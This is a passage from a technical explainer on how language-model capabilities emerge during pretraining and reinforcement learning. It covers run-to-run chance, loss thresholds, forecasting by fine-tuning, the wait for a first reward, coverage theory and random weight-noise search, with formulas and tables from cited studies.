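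Averaging a few runs only partly solves the problem. If half of all runs succeed, the measured success rate has a standard error of 16 percentage points with ten runs and 3.5 points with 200.

### Chance in pretrained language models

For large language models, Zhao and colleagues used a method that takes less compute than hundreds of full training runs. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and trained the models further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. For the smaller model, they repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

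When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. At 10%, the scores split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or more. When the share was above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. The runs also clustered by their loss on MMLU questions, but not by their loss on the training text.

Random guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the runs differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer with one of the four options, rather than in subject knowledge. The larger model scored around 25% or higher in every run with the 10% mixture, but part of this reliability could come from extra training, since it made five passes through the data and the smaller model made two.

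In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The correct question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" begins with "Does", the main clause's auxiliary verb, but a model that always moves the first auxiliary verb would start with "Doesn't". The questions in the training data fitted both rules. On sentences that distinguish the rules, models with three layers scored around 70%, while most models with six layers scored 100% and some scored zero. The larger models applied one rule more consistently, but some applied the wrong one.

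The fifty Pythia runs are more direct evidence because they were all complete pretraining runs. In these runs too, success at repeating a string depended on model size, and the only failures were among the smaller models.

### Pretraining loss as a predictor

Size may matter mostly because larger models reach a lower loss. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and 28 smaller ones on up to 500 billion. On 12 tests, models with the same pretraining loss scored about the same, whatever their size. Scores improved from the start on eight of the tests, but on MMLU, C-Eval and two versions of the GSM8K maths problems they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

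If skills appear at a particular loss, that would explain why larger models acquire them earlier, since larger models need fewer tokens to reach that loss. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found the same pattern in smaller experiments. Larger models learned to recall earlier material after fewer training examples, but one form of recall appeared at a loss of about 0.065 at every model size.

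Models with equal loss can still differ in skill. In Zhao and colleagues' Qwen runs, training losses formed one cluster, but MMLU scores formed two. Du and colleagues' tests average over many questions, which may hide such differences between runs. Their result also holds only for models trained on the same data, because different data can lower the average loss by teaching different skills.

Even if loss predicts skill perfectly, developers must first find the threshold. A developer whose models all have a loss above 2.2 sees flat GSM8K scores and cannot tell that 2.2 is the threshold. Loss can therefore be used to predict when another model will acquire a known skill, but not when a skill that no model has will first appear.

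Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often scores follow the loss closely enough to extrapolate. Of 46 tests in an earlier study, only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 included tests with sudden gains, noisy scores, declining scores or no trend. The pattern could also change with the set-up. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer choices.

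### Forecasting before a skill is visible

The simplest way to anticipate a sudden gain is to use a finer score, such as per-token loss. Suppose this loss on ten-token answers halves each time the model grows tenfold, from 0.69 to 0.35 to 0.17. Exact-match scores would then be about 0.1%, 3% and 18%. The first two models might look equally incapable on a short test, but the third model's score could be predicted from their losses. The prediction holds only if the trend continues, and a new circuit could break it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that extrapolation remains difficult even with carefully chosen scores, and proposes forecasting without a fixed formula for the curve.

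Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for hidden ability by fine-tuning small models, which means training them further on examples of the skill. Fine-tuned models rose above chance at a higher pretraining loss, and more examples increased the shift. The researchers described the scores by

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the pretraining loss, B is the baseline score, A sets how fast the score rises, and E is the loss at which it starts to rise. With D fine-tuning examples, they modelled E as

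E = k × (log D)^α + C,

and fitted k, α and C to the results. To predict what a model could do without fine-tuning, they reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They made the predictions with checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted E was within 0.1 of the true value. They could predict successfully from models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first capable model on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA (a grammar test), and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K figure is a little high, because one prediction made with more data narrowly failed.

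An error of 0.1 in the loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also predicted when LLaMA 2 models would start to solve problems from APPS, a difficult programming test. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. They predicted that improvement would start at a loss 0.15 lower than that model's, which corresponds to about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require training a larger model on the same data.

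For skills that models already have to some degree, OpenAI had made predictions from models trained with 1,000 times less computation. A lead of two to four times is small by comparison, and the four tests covered skills that larger models were already known to have.

It isn't clear whether fine-tuning works by making a rare skill common in the data, which would speed up the formation of a circuit, or by bringing out an ability the model already has. Forecasts are also less certain for skills that combine many others, because a few hundred examples may not teach a small model all the parts.

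### What a larger model changes

Extra heads and neurons let a larger model search more in parallel, but it may also learn more from each step, and developers often train it on more tokens. Ordinary comparisons between finished models don't separate these effects.

To test for parallel search, an experimenter could add heads while keeping the data and the number of steps fixed. If a model with four heads succeeds in 30% of runs and each head has an independent chance of success, a model with eight heads should succeed in 51% of runs and one with sixteen in 76%. In Zhao and colleagues' counting task, adding heads sometimes lowered the success rate, so the extra heads must have done something other than add independent chances.

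Comparing small and large models at the same loss would show how much of the large models' advantage comes from faster learning. If both succeed equally often at that loss, faster learning is enough to explain the advantage. Du and colleagues' results suggest this, but measuring success rates would require an experiment with many seeds.

Having more parameters probably contributed to the largest PaLM model's success on Word in Context, although each result comes from a single run. That model was also trained on more data than the largest GPT-3 model, about 770 billion tokens compared with about 300 billion. These counts are estimated from the training computation, which is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters was trained on about as many tokens as the largest one and scored much lower. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, failed after about 1.2 trillion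 tokens.

Poor tuning can also make small models look worse than they are. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried random training settings, such as the learning rate, on models of different sizes. For a model with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of finding such a setting for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. Reaching 73% for the smaller model takes 16 tries.

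A proper experiment would therefore need well-tuned models of several sizes, each trained with many seeds and different amounts of data. At 160 million parameters and 300 billion tokens, 200 runs would take about 6 × 10^22 operations, a fifth of what it took to train the largest GPT-3 model. At 70 billion parameters, the same 200 runs would take ten times as much computation as training the largest PaLM model.

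## Reinforcement learning and the wait for a first success

Pretraining can provide some gradient toward a skill that a model completely lacks, but reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward provides none until one of the model's own attempts succeeds, however useful the skill would be.

### How a reward changes the model

Training starts from a prompt, such as a maths problem. The model writes an answer one token at a time, drawing each token at random from the probabilities it assigns, so repeated attempts at the same prompt differ. The whole attempt receives an outcome reward, typically 1 if the final answer passes a checker and 0 if it doesn't.

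A checker's verdict has no slope, but the probability of each output does. The expected reward is the sum of π(y) × r(y) over all possible outputs y, where π(y) is the model's probability of producing y and r(y) is the reward. Its slope with respect to the weights equals the average, over outputs sampled from the model, of

r(y) × slope of log π(y).

The policy-gradient update estimates the slope of expected reward from a batch of samples and moves the weights a short distance in that direction, which makes the rewarded outputs more likely. The basic version is called REINFORCE. An output that the model never samples adds nothing to the estimate, even if it would have earned the full reward.

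GRPO, a widely used method for language models, compares several attempts at the same prompt. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is 0.875 and each failure's is −0.125, so the update favours the successful attempt. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero. The reward then has no effect on the weights, though a penalty for drifting away from the original model may still move them.

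With success probability p and group size G, all attempts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that a group is informative is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Success probability p | Informative groups (G = 8) | Groups needed per informative one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 1 |
| 3.5% | 25% | 4 |
| 0.5% | 4% | 25 |
| One in a million | 0.0008% | 125,000 |

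If each step contains 64 groups of eight attempts and every problem has a one-in-a-million success rate, the first informative group takes about 1,950 steps on average. Larger groups hardly help once the extra sampling is counted. At a success rate of 0.5%, a group of 64 attempts is informative 27% of the time, about seven times as often as a group of eight, but it requires eight times as many attempts.

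### After the first success

A single success doesn't end the wait, because one update raises its probability only slightly. A small model shows how long the rest can take. Suppose one weight sets the log-odds of success. The slope of p with respect to this weight is p(1 − p), and the policy gradient moves the weight at a rate of p(1 − p), so p itself grows at the rate

p²(1 − p)².

While the success rate p is small, it grows at a rate of about p², the same kind of growth as in the block model of parity, and the time to reach 50% is roughly 1 divided by the starting rate. It takes 34 units of time from a start of 3.5%, 210 from 0.5% and about a million from one in a million. Raising the success rate from 0.5% to 1% takes nearly half of the 210 units and would hardly show on a graph of reward.

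This calculation uses the exact average gradient, so the plateau doesn't depend on chance. With real samples, chance lengthens the plateau, especially when successes are so rare that most training steps contain none.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the starting probability matters. They rewarded models for producing one exact line from a film. Some models started from their original weights, while others were first fine-tuned on data that included the line. The table gives the probability of producing the line before and after reinforcement learning.

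| Model | Original: before | Original: after | Fine-tuned: before | Fine-tuned: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100% |

Qwen2-7B's reward stayed on a plateau for about 40 steps before rising quickly. The plateau probably wasn't a wait for a first success, since at a starting success rate of 3.5%, a quarter of all groups of eight would already be informative. Clay and colleagues write that Qwen3-1.7B "failed entirely", but its success rate rose about twentyfold, so a longer run might have worked. In the small model above, starting at 0.5% takes about six times as long as starting at 3.5%.

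The models also differ in size, but size does not seem to explain the difference between 3.5% and 0.5%. Both small models learned the line once fine-tuning had raised their starting probability, and the largest model, with a measured starting probability of zero, did not learn it. That measurement used 10,000 samples, so the true probability could still have been as high as about 0.03%.

### Counting the groups in which the new action wins

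A model can also get plenty of reward from a common behaviour without learning a rare skill. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studies this with small text puzzles. In one, a locked chest blocks the exit and the player has a key and a hammer. The key normally works four times out of five, but in one game in 20 the lock has changed and only the hammer works. A failed try with the key looks the same in both cases. After two failures, the chance that the lock has changed is 57%, so a player with one try left should switch to the hammer.

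They trained language models with 10.7 million parameters from scratch on 9 million such games, controlling how often the games showed the switch between tools at the right moment. They then trained each model with reinforcement learning for 102,400 attempts and tested it on nine kinds of obstacle. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools for none of the nine obstacles, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. The runs that succeeded had apparently learned a general rule about trying the other tool.

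When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it. Reinforcement learning made the switch rarer, cutting the small probability the model had given it by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

A count made before reinforcement learning predicted fairly well which runs would take off, meaning that they learned more than half of the nine rules. For each problem i, let q_i be the probability that a single attempt switches to the new tool after two or three failures and then wins. If groups have N attempts and each problem appears r times, the expected number of successful groups is the sum over all problems of

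r × (1 − (1 − q_i)^N).

The model learns to use the new action only from groups in which that action succeeds. If the key opens the chest in some of a group's attempts and jams in others, the mixed rewards change the weights but provide no training signal about the hammer.

About half of the runs took off when about 35 successful groups were expected, compared with about one in ten when 10 were expected and about nine in ten when 80 were. This explains why large groups did badly. Dividing 102,400 attempts into groups of 256 gives only 400 groups. About 20 of these involve a changed lock, so at most about 20 can be successful. Only 1 of 10 runs with groups of 256 took off, compared with 9 of 10 for groups of 4 or 16. When the same 400 problems were shown eight times each, all ten runs took off.

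The shape of the curve shows how closely the process resembles blind search. If every successful group had the same independent chance of triggering the change, and 35 gave a 50% chance, then 10 would give 18% and 80 would give 79%. If the change instead required exactly 35 successes, it would almost never happen in a run with only 10 expected. The measured curve lies between these two cases, so successes seem to build on one another, but chance still matters a lot.

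Restarting a blind search does not change its chance of success, but in this experiment restarts made success less likely. With a fixed budget spent on a single run, 9 of 10 seeds had at least one success. Splitting the same budget into two, four or eight separate runs from the original model reduced that number to 7, 5 and 3. Runs that looked like failures had been making progress, which restarting discarded.

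More attempts could also overcome rarity. With four or eight times the usual budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, which none had learned with the usual budget. The fitted curve gives 15.1 successes, but this isn't an independent forecast, because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted it to all 400 of their runs that started from original models.

The figure of 35 is specific to this world and this training recipe. Lower learning rates or plain SGD made it two to three times as large. A curve the researchers fitted across different recipes failed to predict results for lower learning rates or other model sizes when they left those out of the fit. They hoped to repeat the test on a 7-billion-parameter model, but it couldn't play whole games reliably enough.

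### What the theory of coverage proves

Some theorems connect a model's coverage, the probability it already gives to successful outputs, to the amount of computation training requires. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, considered algorithms that can use a language model only by sampling from it. Let C be the largest factor by which the best policy, the ideal assignment of probabilities to outputs, raises the probability of any output relative to the original model. If the best policy almost always gives an answer that the original model gives once in a million attempts, C is about a million.

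In the worst case, any such algorithm needs at least on the order of

min(C, e^(R/β))

samples, where R is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The second term is there because the penalty also limits the best policy. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy can't raise any probability more than about 22,000-fold, so a one-in-a-million answer would stay below 2.2%.

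This limit applies to sampling, not to the number of outputs that someone has to check. Foster and colleagues point to another algorithm for which the number of checked outputs needed doesn't depend on coverage, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Sparse parity has a similar gap between the data and the computation it requires. The theorem covers models in which training adjusts only the weights on fixed features, so it is at best suggestive for a full language model.

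Good coverage at the start doesn't guarantee a short wait either. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that REINFORCE can undergo what they call coverage collapse, in which it loses coverage while its average reward rises at every step.

A policy gradient update can raise the average reward while making the best answer less likely. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a 20% chance, another answer earns 0.9 and has a 60% chance, and a thousand worthless answers share the remaining 20%. The average reward is 0.74. If each answer has its own adjustable score, the update changes each score in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That is 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 for the best answer and 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096 for the second. The second answer's score rises enough faster that the best answer's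 probability falls.

The dip in this example is small. In the theorem's worst case, the best answer starts with probability at least one sixth, so a few samples would be enough to find it. Yet before the average reward gets within ε of the maximum, the probability of the best answer falls to roughly e^(−1/√ε), ignoring constants in the exponent. For ε = 0.0001, that is e^(−100). The slope is then almost zero, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. This happens even with exact gradients, and a penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't prevent it.

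With one prompt and a pass-or-fail reward, coverage can't collapse in this way, because the average reward is the probability of success. But with many prompts, a model may improve on the easy ones while its rare successes on a hard one become rarer, in much the same way as the hammer did.

The penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also analysed a remedy that some developers already use, which is to periodically replace that copy with the current model. If rewards were pass or fail and training reached its exact optimum before each replacement, each such stage would multiply the odds of success by a fixed factor. With a factor of e, about 2.7, a success rate of 0.1% would reach one half in seven stages.

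However, each stage takes many gradient steps. For simplified versions of GRPO and a related method, PPO, the proved upper limit on the total number of steps grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the starting probability of a best answer. Rarity still raises this limit, but the exponential delay disappears. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

### Long plateaus and sudden success

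A plateau can last for hundreds of steps and still end in success. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model programming puzzles in an invented language. The model had to write a program that accepts strings of coloured tape containing a given pattern. It failed all 128 attempts at each problem in the chosen family of puzzles, and ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress.

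Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when almost no programs passed every test. When they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

The model probably had some successes during the plateau. Each step included 768 attempts, 16 for each of 48 prompts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced a success about every 13 steps. Those successes could have been raising the rate unnoticed. Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking. In supervised grokking, however, the network fits its training examples before the delay, while here the reward on the training problems was itself close to zero during the plateau.

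Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* how easier tasks can end such a plateau. In their theoretical task, a small transformer follows a list of L instructions. Each instruction changes the current state to another of d possible states, and the model gets a reward only if the final state is right. The model can already carry out any single instruction, but it has to learn which one to attend to at each step.

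The model can learn short lists directly through training. On long lists, it starts at about the 1/d success rate of a random guess. Nearly all its rewards come from lucky guesses after wrong steps, so the rewards carry almost no information about the right steps, and the gradient shrinks exponentially with the list's length L.

Training on lists of mixed lengths solves this problem because every length needs the same attention skill. Short lists keep making the model's attention more accurate even after it solves nearly all of them, and eventually its attention is accurate enough for the model to solve longer lists. Like the shorter terms in a staircase target, the easy tasks provide a gradient towards parts of the hard task's solution.

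The size of the gaps between lengths matters a great deal. Let C be the greatest length that training can learn directly, and let each length in the mix be R times the one before. The theorem compares the waits between a success rate of 99% at one length and 1% at the next. Leaving out shared factors, the wait is at most of order

d^(CR/(C + R) − 1)

for a moderate R, but of order d^(C − 1) if the gaps are very large. With C = 4, R = 2 and d = 100, that is about 5 compared with a million. In the large-gap case, the rise from 1% to 99% is then quick compared with the wait before it, which produces a long plateau and a sudden jump.

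These results are for very large d, in a model whose other layers stay fixed. But Huang, Wen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. Small increases in length gave steady progress, while large gaps left the longer problems at zero for long periods, in some cases with no later jump.

### Does reinforcement learning add capabilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new capabilities or only makes existing ones reliable. Yue and colleagues argued for the second view in 2025, using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. According to Sun and colleagues' summary of the results, models trained with reinforcement learning beat their original versions at k = 1, but the original versions matched or beat them when k was large.

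Clay and colleagues list several later papers, including one from 2026 by Akgül and colleagues, that also describe reinforcement learning as moving probability between behaviours a model already has. Clay and colleagues' own results with pass-or-fail rewards fit this view, since a model that never produced the film quote never learned it. The 90 failed runs in the puzzle world fit it too.

Clay and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that random rewards, which contain no information about the right answer, can improve a Qwen maths model when the training prompts are all maths problems. The model apparently became more likely to give answers it already favoured, which were often right. The same treatment cut an OLMo model's score on the GSM8K maths problems from 86% to about 32%. A higher benchmark score is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned something new from its rewards.

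The crossing of the pass@k curves is weaker evidence than it looks, because an average over problems can hide large gains on a few of them. Suppose that the original model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on a test per attempt, while the trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model then scores 60% at every k, while the original model's score rises from 5% at k = 1 to 99.9% at k = 128. The trained model has lost some rare successes, but the curves could still have crossed if its 60% had included problems that the original model solved once in a billion attempts.

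Failing all k attempts also doesn't prove that the original model can't solve a problem, however large k is. If 128 attempts all fail, the success probability is below about 2.3% at 95% confidence, but it could be 1% or 10^(−20). Ruling out a success probability above one in a million at the same confidence level would take about 3 million failed attempts.

Success at large k can also be misleading. On a test whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing gets 63% of problems right at least once in 1,000 attempts. A correct final number is therefore weak evidence of a correct method unless someone checks the working.

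In some experiments, training took models well beyond what they could practically do before. Sun and colleagues trained a model that went from no successes in 128 attempts per problem to solving nearly every problem. They also cite Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that longer training extended what models could do on puzzles the original versions handled badly. In one of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' runs, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the rule from other obstacles.

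Combining skills is another way to get past the original model's limits. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with separate problems for features such as gravity and moving containers. Its success rate rose from near zero to 60–70% on problems that combined two features, which it had never trained on. But its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising special starting positions that make the motion repeat exactly.

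Part of the dispute is about what "capability" means. A language model gives every possible output some probability, so in a strict sense reinforcement learning only raises probabilities that were already above zero. But a model that gives each token of a 100-token program a one-in-ten chance would write the whole program on average once in 10^100 attempts, and hardly anyone would say it already had the skill. If a capability is something a model can do reliably, then training that raises its success rate from one in 10,000 to nearly 100% adds a capability.

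On this reading, the two sides' experiments are compatible. With only a pass-or-fail reward and too few attempts, training mostly strengthens what the model already does fairly often. It can do much more than that if something else makes the first successes likely enough to occur.

### Ways to get the first reward

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) compared several remedies on a simple search problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and has to find the path from the centre to a given end point. With ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never succeeded, even after ordinary reinforcement learning. The table lists these results alongside those from Clay and colleagues and Sun and colleagues.

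| Change to training | Task | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix in easier problems | Star graph | 0% | About 85% |
| Reward partial matches | Film quote, Qwen3-1.7B | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Reward correct steps | One competition maths problem | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Reward tests passed, then only full passes | Tape puzzles | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| Fine-tune on the answer first | Film quote, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 100% |
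| Reward the best of several attempts | Star graph | 0% | 0% |

Easier problems help by providing early rewards for a skill that the hard problem also needs. Half of the training graphs in the successful mixture had five branches of five nodes. A model trained only on these easier graphs solved about 65% of the hard ones, so most of the skill transferred.

But a model doesn't learn the right skill from every easier problem. Mixing in graphs with two branches of five nodes didn't help, because the model learned to try two branches and then answer. Graphs with five branches of two nodes didn't help either, because the model could solve them by looking up a single connection. In both cases the training reward levelled off near one half, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the rest.

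Sun and colleagues compared two sets of practice puzzles of similar difficulty. Practice on matching patterns led to success on the tape puzzles, which also involve patterns, but practice on comparing numbers did not. Someone choosing easier problems therefore needs to know which skills make up the hard one, or else try several kinds of problem.

Partial rewards give failed attempts different scores, so a group with no complete success can still provide a training signal. But the model may learn to collect partial credit and then stop improving. In Clay and colleagues' maths experiment, a language model judged five steps of the solution, and a wrong answer could earn at most 0.6. One version of the model, which they had first trained to avoid the correct answer, reached an average reward of about 0.6 but never got the answer right. Partial rewards also failed when the starting probability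 was too low, as with Qwen3-8B on the film quote and a harder family of tape puzzles.

The maths result is less general than it looks, because the researchers designed the five steps for that one problem. Rewarding steps like these requires someone who already knows the solution. Program tests are easier to provide, since they can measure partial success even when no one knows what the finished program looks like.

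Some methods instead estimate the value of each step by running more attempts from that point. Prakash and Buvanesh tested two of these on the star graph, and the success rate stayed at zero with both. If every continuation fails, all the steps get the same value, so the extra attempts provide no information. When they estimated the values with a stronger model that could solve the task, about half the steps got a useful signal, but the answers of the model being trained often turned into repeated characters. They suggest the two models behaved too differently for the signal to help. They had to write their own versions of several methods, so better implementations might do better.

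Hints from a teacher shorten the part of a solution that the model must find by itself. If a solution has five steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.1, it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. Given the first three steps, it succeeds once in 100, and the share of informative groups of eight attempts rises from 0.008% to 7.7%. Huang, Wen and colleagues cite two such methods, POPE and PrefixRL. Fine-tuning on complete solutions goes further by directly raising the model's initial probability of success. For their theoretical task, Huang, Wen and colleagues proved that a model supervised on every intermediate state can learn lists that are too long to learn from outcome rewards alone.

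Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the plateau on the tape puzzles. Replaying earlier successful attempts made the jump come earlier, but the rise after it was slower. Letting the model see which tests it had failed and continue its answer also made the jump come earlier, but made training less stable.

Training can also favour rare successes by rewarding the model when at least one of N attempts succeeds, instead of rewarding its average success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the objective is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and its slope is N(1 − p)^(N − 1) times the slope of p. For N = 8, this gives a problem with a success rate of 1% about 7.5 times its usual weight, and one with a success rate of 50% only 0.06 times. Hard problems therefore count for more, but the estimated slope is still zero when none of the sampled attempts succeeds.

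On the star graph, this objective produced no successes and sometimes made the model worse. When nearly all attempts fail, the objective puts large weights on the failures, and strongly lowering their probabilities made the model produce repeated characters. The same objective worked on a much easier version of the graph, where the model already succeeded about 20% of the time.

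## Random search around pretrained weights

Reinforcement learning samples a model's outputs until one succeeds. Another approach is to sample models, by adding random noise to the weights and testing each result. This has practically no chance of success when starting from untrained weights, but a few hundred tries can be enough when starting from the weights of a large pretrained model.

### The share of random changes that help

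Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how often such noise helps. They added an independent, normally distributed random number with standard deviation σ to every weight and tested the model before and after. The solution density for a margin m is the probability that

score with noise ≥ original score + m.

The density δ plays the same part as p in blind search, so the chance of at least one hit reaches 95% after about 3/δ tries. That is about 300 tries at a density of 1% and about 3 million at one in a million. Each try runs the altered model on a set of problems, so with 200 problems the first search takes 60,000 answers and the second takes 600 million.

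Gan and Isola set σ to 0.005 and tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of noisy copies that at least matched the original rose between the smallest and largest models, from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

These figures are for a margin of zero, which makes them look more impressive than they are. If noise left a model's ability unchanged, the model would still match or beat its original score about half the time by luck. Much of the rise may therefore occur because large models tolerate noise that damages small ones. The density at positive margins, such as a 5% improvement, is better evidence, and it also rose steadily with model size.

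The pretraining data also matters. In a small experiment, Gan and Isola trained a network to predict the next value of a curve, then tested whether any of 1,000 copies of the network with noise added to their weights could continue a particular straight line.

- **No pretraining.** Small noise hardly changed the predictions, and larger noise produced no good continuation.
- **Pretraining on many kinds of curve.** The copies continued the line in many different ways, and the best of them fitted it well.
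- **Pretraining on straight lines only.** The original network was already nearly perfect, so noise had nothing to add.

Random search worked only in the second case, where the network had learned several kinds of continuation and noise could shift it towards the right one.

### Why the number of weights may not matter

Random steps carry a 1/d penalty, where d is nominally the number of weights. As with mutation, only the directions that affect the score count toward d, so the penalty does not necessarily rule out random search in a model with billions of weights.

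Suppose the loss has a downhill slope of G, curves upward at rate C along r directions, and is flat along all the others. The noise moves the weights a distance σz along the downhill direction, where z is a standard normal number. It also moves them by about σ along each of the r curved directions, which costs about Cσ²/2 each. The loss therefore falls by roughly

σGz − rCσ²/2,

so the noise helps if z is greater than rCσ/(2G). With G = C = 1 and σ = 0.005, the chance is about 40% for r = 100 and 0.6% for r = 1,000. For r = 10,000, it is below 10^(−130). The total number of weights does not appear in the formula. What counts is r, the effective dimension, and a tenfold change in it can separate an easy search from a hopeless one. Weaker noise raises the chance towards one half, but the gains shrink with it.

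Some evidence suggests that the effective dimension is low in pretrained models. Gan and Isola cite Liang and colleagues (2026), who found that a few directions account for most of the improvement in reward during fine-tuning. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, cite TinyLoRA, which brought a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 parameters. But the TinyLoRA result shows how few directions are enough to improve a model, while r in the formula counts the directions in which noise does harm.

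### Sampling, selecting and voting

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt. It makes 5,000 noisy copies of a model, with σ between 0.001 and 0.003, and scores each on 200 training examples. The 50 best copies then answer every new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. No copy depends on another, so all 5,000 can run at once. With 2,000 copies on a cluster of 200 processors, the search took 3.2 minutes and raised a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model's score on Countdown from about 65% to 70%.

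They compared RandOpt with GRPO, with PPO, and with evolution strategies, a form of mutation with selection that makes use of the losing mutants too. At each step, evolution strategies create a set of noisy copies and update the weights by

new weights = old weights + learning rate × average of (score × noise).

The average gives more weight to noise that led to high scores, so it is a rough estimate of the direction that increases the score. The table gives accuracy in percent for instruction-tuned models.

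| Model and test | Original | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Countdown | 0.1 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 10.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 63.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B, classifying chemical reactions | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 |

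The success of evolution strategies is evidence of a low effective dimension, because they used only 30 copies of the model per step, for 167 steps. With N copies and r relevant directions, the squared alignment of the estimated direction with the true one is about N/(N + r). If all 3 billion weights of the Qwen model mattered equally, the squared alignment would be about one part in 100 million, and 167 steps would achieve practically nothing. With r = 1,000, the squared alignment would be about 3%.

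The failure of PPO and GRPO on Llama is odd. If the model had a 10.8% chance of solving each Countdown problem, 60% of groups of eight attempts would contain both a success and a failure, so GRPO should have had plenty to learn from. Poor tuning is one possible explanation.

Gan and Isola intended all the methods to use the same amount of training computation, but by their formula, the settings they list give PPO about half as much as RandOpt. GRPO gets about 6.5 times as much as RandOpt, if its batch size is the number of questions.

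RandOpt also takes more compute to use than the other methods in the table, because it needs 50 answers per question and they need one. Its search takes a million answers, and the 49 extra answers per question exceed that total after about 20,400 questions. When the other methods also voted over 50 answers, they reached about 79% on Countdown with OLMo, compared with 85% for RandOpt. On GSM8K, evolution strategies with voting beat RandOpt on all six models.

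Distillation removes most of this extra computation. Gan and Isola fine-tuned the original model on the ensemble's answers to hard training questions, which added about 2% to the training computation. On GSM8K, this raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 58.8% to 74.9% with one answer per question, close to the ensemble's 76.4%.

### How much comes from formatting and voting

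Some of RandOpt's gain came from formatting answers correctly rather than solving more problems. On GSM8K, a strict checker rejected correct answers that didn't follow a particular marker. Under this checker, Gan and Isola found that fixing the format added 19.0 percentage points to the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score, and correcting wrong answers added 12.3. These figures imply that the original model scored only about 56% under the strict checker, so the 79.8% in the table must come from more lenient scoring.

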